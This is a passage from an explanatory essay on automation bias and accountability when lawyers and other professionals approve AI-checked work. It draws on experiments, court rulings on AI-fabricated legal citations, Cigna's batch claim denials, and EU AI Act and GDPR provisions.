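A lawyer who expects to explain her approval has another reason to look for evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied this in several experiments, with mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making some pilots trained on computerised cockpits accountable did not significantly change their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had made them accountable.

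That comparison doesn't show that feeling accountable made the pilots careful, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) also linked the benefit to whether people saw themselves as accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) reported that accountability improved performance.

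In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable. Overall, accountability seems more likely to help than to harm, but signing a form may not be enough to make a lawyer feel accountable.

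The pilots also tended to "remember" signals they had expected but that were not there. A lawyer asked months later why she approved a clause could remember comparing it with the statute when she never did, so her notes from the time are better evidence than her memory.

### One sequence for the German contracts

Suppose the check has flagged 125 of the firm's 1,000 German contracts and passed the other 875. The table combines the procedures into one review and shows what supports each step.

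| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| 1. The firm mixes the 125 flagged contracts with 150 random passes and removes the verdicts. | Probability theory for the sample, reasoning for the mixing |
| 2. It adds 20 copies of other contracts with planted faults of several kinds. | Experiments with letter searches, and airport practice |
| 3. The lawyer reads each contract beside the law and the firm's sales plan, and records her judgement. | Experiment with online workers, for a simpler task |
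| 4. She sees the verdicts with their evidence, and a list of what no check covered. | Reasoning |
| 5. She answers every question on which the check withheld its verdict. | Experiment with clinicians for withholding, reasoning for the compulsory answer |
| 6. She records why she changed any judgement and may have to explain it to a colleague. | Mixed experiments on accountability |
| 7. A second lawyer reads 30 random contracts from the pile without seeing the first one's notes. | Mixed experiments |
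| 8. The firm counts the missed faults and repairs the checks that passed them. | Reasoning |

No experiment has tested the whole sequence, and the steps may interfere with each other. For example, a lawyer who knows that some of the contracts contain planted faults may spend her time looking for artificial mistakes. The firm should compare the sequence with its present procedure on contracts whose faults it already knows.

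### Does this use up the time that automation saved?

One objection is that the firm bought the checks to avoid this much reading. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour to read a contract and ten minutes to go through the verdicts afterwards. The sequence then takes about 374 hours: 295 for first readings, 30 for second readings and 49 for the verdicts. Reading every contract would take 1,000 hours and reading only the flagged ones would take 125, so the checks could have saved 875 hours. The sequence takes about 249 hours more than reading only the flagged contracts, which is more than a quarter of that saving.

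The objection is decisive for a small firm. A firm with 100 contracts can't draw a sample of 150, so its lawyer might as well read them all. The objection is much weaker for a large firm, because the audit, the planted faults and the second readings can stay at 200 contracts however many the firm checks. Those 200 contracts add 160% to the reading when the check flags 125 contracts, but only 16% when it flags 1,250.

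The faults the audit finds directly don't justify the lawyer's time. If a missed fault costs the firm as much as 20 needless reviews, finding three faults in 150 contracts saves the equivalent of 60 reviews, but the lawyer also has to read 147 sound contracts, a net loss of 87 reviews. If the firm uses the findings to repair the check, and the repair stops five faults in later contracts, it saves another 100 reviews and the audit is worthwhile. A firm that leaves the check unchanged has mostly wasted the lawyer's time.

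## Who is answerable for faulty work that passed the checks?

Suppose the German contract passes every check, the lawyer approves it, and the firm publishes it with a withdrawal period that wrongly starts when the buyer orders. Buyers keep their legal right to withdraw whatever the contract says, and because the firm gave them wrong information, it may have to accept returns for up to a year longer. If an outside lawyer approved the contract carelessly, the firm can claim its loss from her. She may then try to recover the money from the company that sold the check.

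### What a signature means

In licensed professions, the person who signs the work normally remains responsible for it, whatever tool produced or checked it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as she can tell after a reasonable inquiry. A federal appeals court has held that this inquiry requires, at a minimum, reading the authorities she cites. In England and Wales, a solicitor remains accountable for work that others do on her behalf. The High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that a lawyer who relies on AI research has the same responsibility as one who relies on a trainee's work.

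The rule doesn't make the signatory pay for every fault, because a negligence claim normally requires a lack of reasonable care. A lawyer who compared the clause with the statute but misread a difficult provision might not be liable. But she has to be able to show what she did, and a record that the contract passed an automated check isn't evidence of her own review.

### Fabricated citations

Most court decisions on this question concern invented citations. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 in December. The database listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, put the count at 2,184 by 10 October.

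Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are American by Vaquill's count, and 885 of those involve people who represented themselves. Lawyers account for 587 of the American cases, and the database records a professional sanction in 116 of these. The database cannot show how often AI-assisted filings contain false citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are or how many false citations went unnoticed.

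In *Ndaryiyumvire v Birmingham City University*, Judge Charman (2025) had to decide who should pay for two invented cases cited in an application to an English court. A solicitor's office staff had drafted the application using LEAP, a widely used program for managing legal cases, which suggested both. The invented cases had citation numbers belonging to real cases on unrelated subjects. The solicitor was ill and had not read the draft when a member of staff signed it above his printed name and filed it.

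The solicitor said that his firm had used LEAP for more than six years, that it carried the Law Society's logo, and that nobody had warned him it could invent cases. Charman accepted that using LEAP was probably reasonable, but said the problem was "what was done with the product of LEAP". He also held that time pressure never excuses filing inaccurate documents.

Charman ordered the firm, not the solicitor, to pay the costs it had caused the university, and called the mistake mainly a failure of management. Hands reports in *Alexander Bradford secures wasted costs order against solicitor's firm*, an account from the chambers of the university's barrister, that the costs were on the indemnity basis, which means doubts about the amount are resolved in the university's favour. Charman also criticised the solicitor for not explaining whether he had told LEAP's makers about the problem or asked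 them how it happened.

### Filings that had already passed a check

The solicitor's staff had filed a draft that nobody had checked. In other cases, lawyers said the work had been checked, but that did not protect them. In February 2026, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla dealt with a lawyer whose brief cited about 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. The lawyer said he had run the brief three times through AI programs, including a citation checker, and admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself. He suggested that the automated check had introduced the errors and that he had mistaken them for corrections.

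Failla did not believe this, and found that he had used AI to generate the false citations and never verified them. She did not object to lawyers using AI or consulting later decisions that cite a case, but held that they must also read the case itself. After he submitted false citations in two more documents, she entered judgment against his client without deciding the underlying dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client's remedy is now to sue the lawyer for malpractice.

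Failla explains that a court acting on its own initiative must find bad faith before it imposes sanctions of this kind. A lawyer who honestly trusted a checker's passing result might therefore escape them, but her client could still sue her for negligence.

Judge Amit Mehta sanctioned a lawyer who had used two writing tools and the citation checker from Lexis, a legal database. According to National Law Review's *More Sanctions + Inquiries Against Lawyers + Judges for Cite Hallucinations* (2025), the brief cited nine cases, all incorrectly, and Mehta called the lawyer's conduct reckless because nobody had verified them. That reasoning applies whether the tool missed the errors or the lawyer ignored its warnings. The ABA Journal describes another sanctioned lawyer, who argued that someone had obviously checked his brief because the judge had received a report from Westlaw, a rival database.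 Such a report shows that someone ran the tool, not that anyone corrected what it found.

A second human review can also fail. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm with more than 900 lawyers, told a judge that its staff had not followed its AI policies and that a secondary review had missed the false citations. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* describes a Kansas patent case in which two of the lawyers who signed the documents had not read them, and a third had read them without checking the citations. The judge found "simply no oversight" by any of them.

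In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an outline containing invented citations passed from one law firm to another. Futurism's *If You Can't Pay the Fine, Don't Do the Crime* quotes the ruling's statement that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research, and reports that 9 of the 27 citations in the resulting brief were wrong. An extra signature or firm seems to add little if everyone can assume someone else did the checking.

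Someone other than the person who used the AI tool may be penalized for its errors. In a Chicago lead-poisoning case, the judge fined the lawyer who signed the motion $10,000 and his firm $49,500, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. The judge did not sanction the lawyer who had reportedly used ChatGPT and failed to check its answer.

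The traditional rule is easy to apply to fabricated citations, because a lawyer can check in minutes whether a decision exists. The rulings give less guidance on subtle faults that a careful reviewer might also have missed.

### When there is no time to review

The rule is fair only if the person signing has time to examine the work. Reading all 1,000 German contracts takes the lawyer 1,000 hours. If the firm gives her 125 hours and asks her to sign every one, she has seven and a half minutes for each. By signing, she states that she has reviewed the contracts, although the firm has decided to trust the check.

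That decision may be sensible, since only 2.3% of the contracts that pass are faulty. But it is a business decision about how much risk to accept, so the manager who makes it should sign for it, and the lawyer should sign only the contracts she has read.

In 2023, the non-profit news organisation ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported an extreme case of approval in name only. The American health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to label certain tests and procedures "not medically necessary", and its doctors then signed off the denials in batches. According to internal spreadsheets, the doctors refused 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

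At that rate, the 300,000 denials took the doctors 100 hours in total. At four minutes each, they would have taken 20,000 hours, which is about two months of full-time work for 60 doctors. Even four minutes may be too short. That was Cigna's target for a different kind of review, in which doctors decide in advance whether to approve expensive treatment. A later investigation, reposted by the physicians' group PNHP, quotes a former Cigna doctor whose colleagues complained that they couldn't do those cases well in that time.

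Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them. It also rejected the account in a statement to the trade publication Becker's, whose article *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the system speeds up payment for routine, low-cost screenings. That may be true of the claims it approves, but it doesn't explain how a doctor could assess a denial in about a second. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica that the system was used to reject claims quickly.

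In March 2025 a federal court in California allowed parts of a proposed class action over PXDX to proceed. Since January 2025 a California law, SB 1120, has required a licensed clinician, not an AI tool, to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The law sets no minimum time for that decision, so an insurer could still give its clinicians too little time to make it properly.

### What professional bodies require of reviewers

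Professional rules increasingly address the managers who control reviewers' time, as well as the reviewers themselves. The table compares some of them.

| Rule | Who is answerable | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitors' code, England and Wales | The solicitor | Accountability for work that others do on her behalf |
| *Ayinde*, High Court in London | Lawyers who rely on AI research, and those who run firms | Checking against authoritative sources, and measures to make sure staff do so |
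| Formal Opinion 512, American Bar Association | The lawyer, and managers in the firm | Clear policies on AI, and verification suited to the tool and the task |
| ISA 220 (Revised), international auditing standard | The partner in charge of the audit | Direction, supervision and review of the team's work |

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a recent state court rule that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. It also mentions a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised legal research tools gave invented or false information 17% to 33% of the time. Current tools may do better, but lawyers evidently could not skip the check just because a tool was made for them.

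Accounting firms work under more detailed rules on review than law firms do. ISA 220 lists automation bias among the biases that can impair an auditor's judgement. For audits of listed companies, a related standard requires a review by someone outside the audit team. The partner leading the audit is still fully responsible for it.

None of these rules specifies how long a review should take or how many faults the reviewer should find. A professional body could set a minimum detection rate, as the EU does for airport screeners, though it would first need realistic planted faults to test reviewers with.

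### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), the provider must enable those people "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output, a tendency known as automation bias.

This duty does not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas, such as hiring and education, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The firm's contract check probably won't count as high-risk, because checking a company's sales contracts is not one of the listed uses.

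Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the provision for requiring awareness without specifying a remedy. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to display a notice. Skitka's experiment with warnings suggests that a notice would do little to reduce automation bias.

Another problem is that the duty falls only on the provider. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, controls the reviewers' workload, training and deadlines. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to the extent that they control the causes of that bias.

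Enforcement would be difficult too. One wrong approval rarely proves automation bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists who examine how the oversight worked, including how long each decision took. A record of 1.2 seconds per decision would be strong evidence, but most cases will be less clear.

One proposal is that the technical standards accompanying the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Providers and deployers would then have to keep up with evidence on what reduces bias. This is more demanding than a warning, though the research is still too unsettled to give them a definite list of measures. The standards should also cover the opposite mistake, because a provider concerned only with over-reliance might make its system express so many doubts that reviewers start rejecting good advice.

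### When a score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union has addressed a related question under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The article gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has consented. An organisation might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve each result.

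SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that this can be true even when the person who formally decides has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

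Under the ruling, whoever produced the score can still be responsible even if a person gave the final approval. The same reasoning could apply to a European insurer whose doctors approved automated denials as quickly as Cigna's reportedly did. The ruling doesn't cover the German contract, because a verdict on a contract is not a decision about a particular person.

### Should the seller of the check share the liability?

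One position is that liability should stay with the lawyer who signs off on a contract and with her firm. The client then knows whom to sue and doesn't have to find out which of several programs failed. The lawyer can also refuse to sign, and unlike the seller of the check, she knows what the contract is for. If a pass reduced her liability, she would have less reason to look for faults that the check missed. The seller might also protect itself by flagging almost everything, and the false alarms could make reviewers less careful.

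One argument for sharing liability is that many people use the same check. Haber's *The Invisible Ripple Effect* argues that professional liability rules were designed for human errors and suit AI errors badly, because an AI error can spread to thousands of users at once. If a seller encodes the Directive wrongly, the mistake affects every firm that buys the check, whereas a lawyer who misreads it affects only her own clients. The lawyer usually can't inspect the encoded rule, but the seller can correct it for everyone.

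Suppose 200 firms use a check with an outdated withdrawal rule, and each loses €2,000 as a result. Correcting the rule would cost the seller €10,000. No single firm would pay €10,000 to avoid a loss of €2,000, although together they lose €400,000. If the seller bears a share *v* of the losses, it gains by correcting the rule when

v × total losses > cost of the correction

Any share above 2.5% is enough here. At 10%, the seller would owe €40,000, while each firm would still bear €1,800 and have almost as much reason to review its contracts carefully. In practice, the share would have to be higher, because many firms would never discover the fault or trace it to the check.

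Sharing liability therefore need not weaken the signatory's duty to the client. The client can claim from the lawyer, who can then recover part of the money from the seller. A firm and a seller could already agree to this by contract, but software sellers commonly limit their liability, and a small firm has little power to negotiate. A new EU directive on product liability will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It applies to injury and damage to private property or data, but not to purely financial losses like the firm's.

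A fair division of the loss would depend on why the faulty work passed. If the seller advertised a check for the length and start of the withdrawal period, and the check passed a clause that wrongly started the period at the order, the seller should bear part of the loss. If nobody had claimed that the check covered subscriptions, the firm and its lawyer should answer for a missing subscription clause. If the mistake was in the firm's own rubric, the seller of the model that applied the rubric did nothing wrong. To decide this, a court would need the seller's description of what the check covers, the check's verdict on the clause and the lawyer's notes on what she read.
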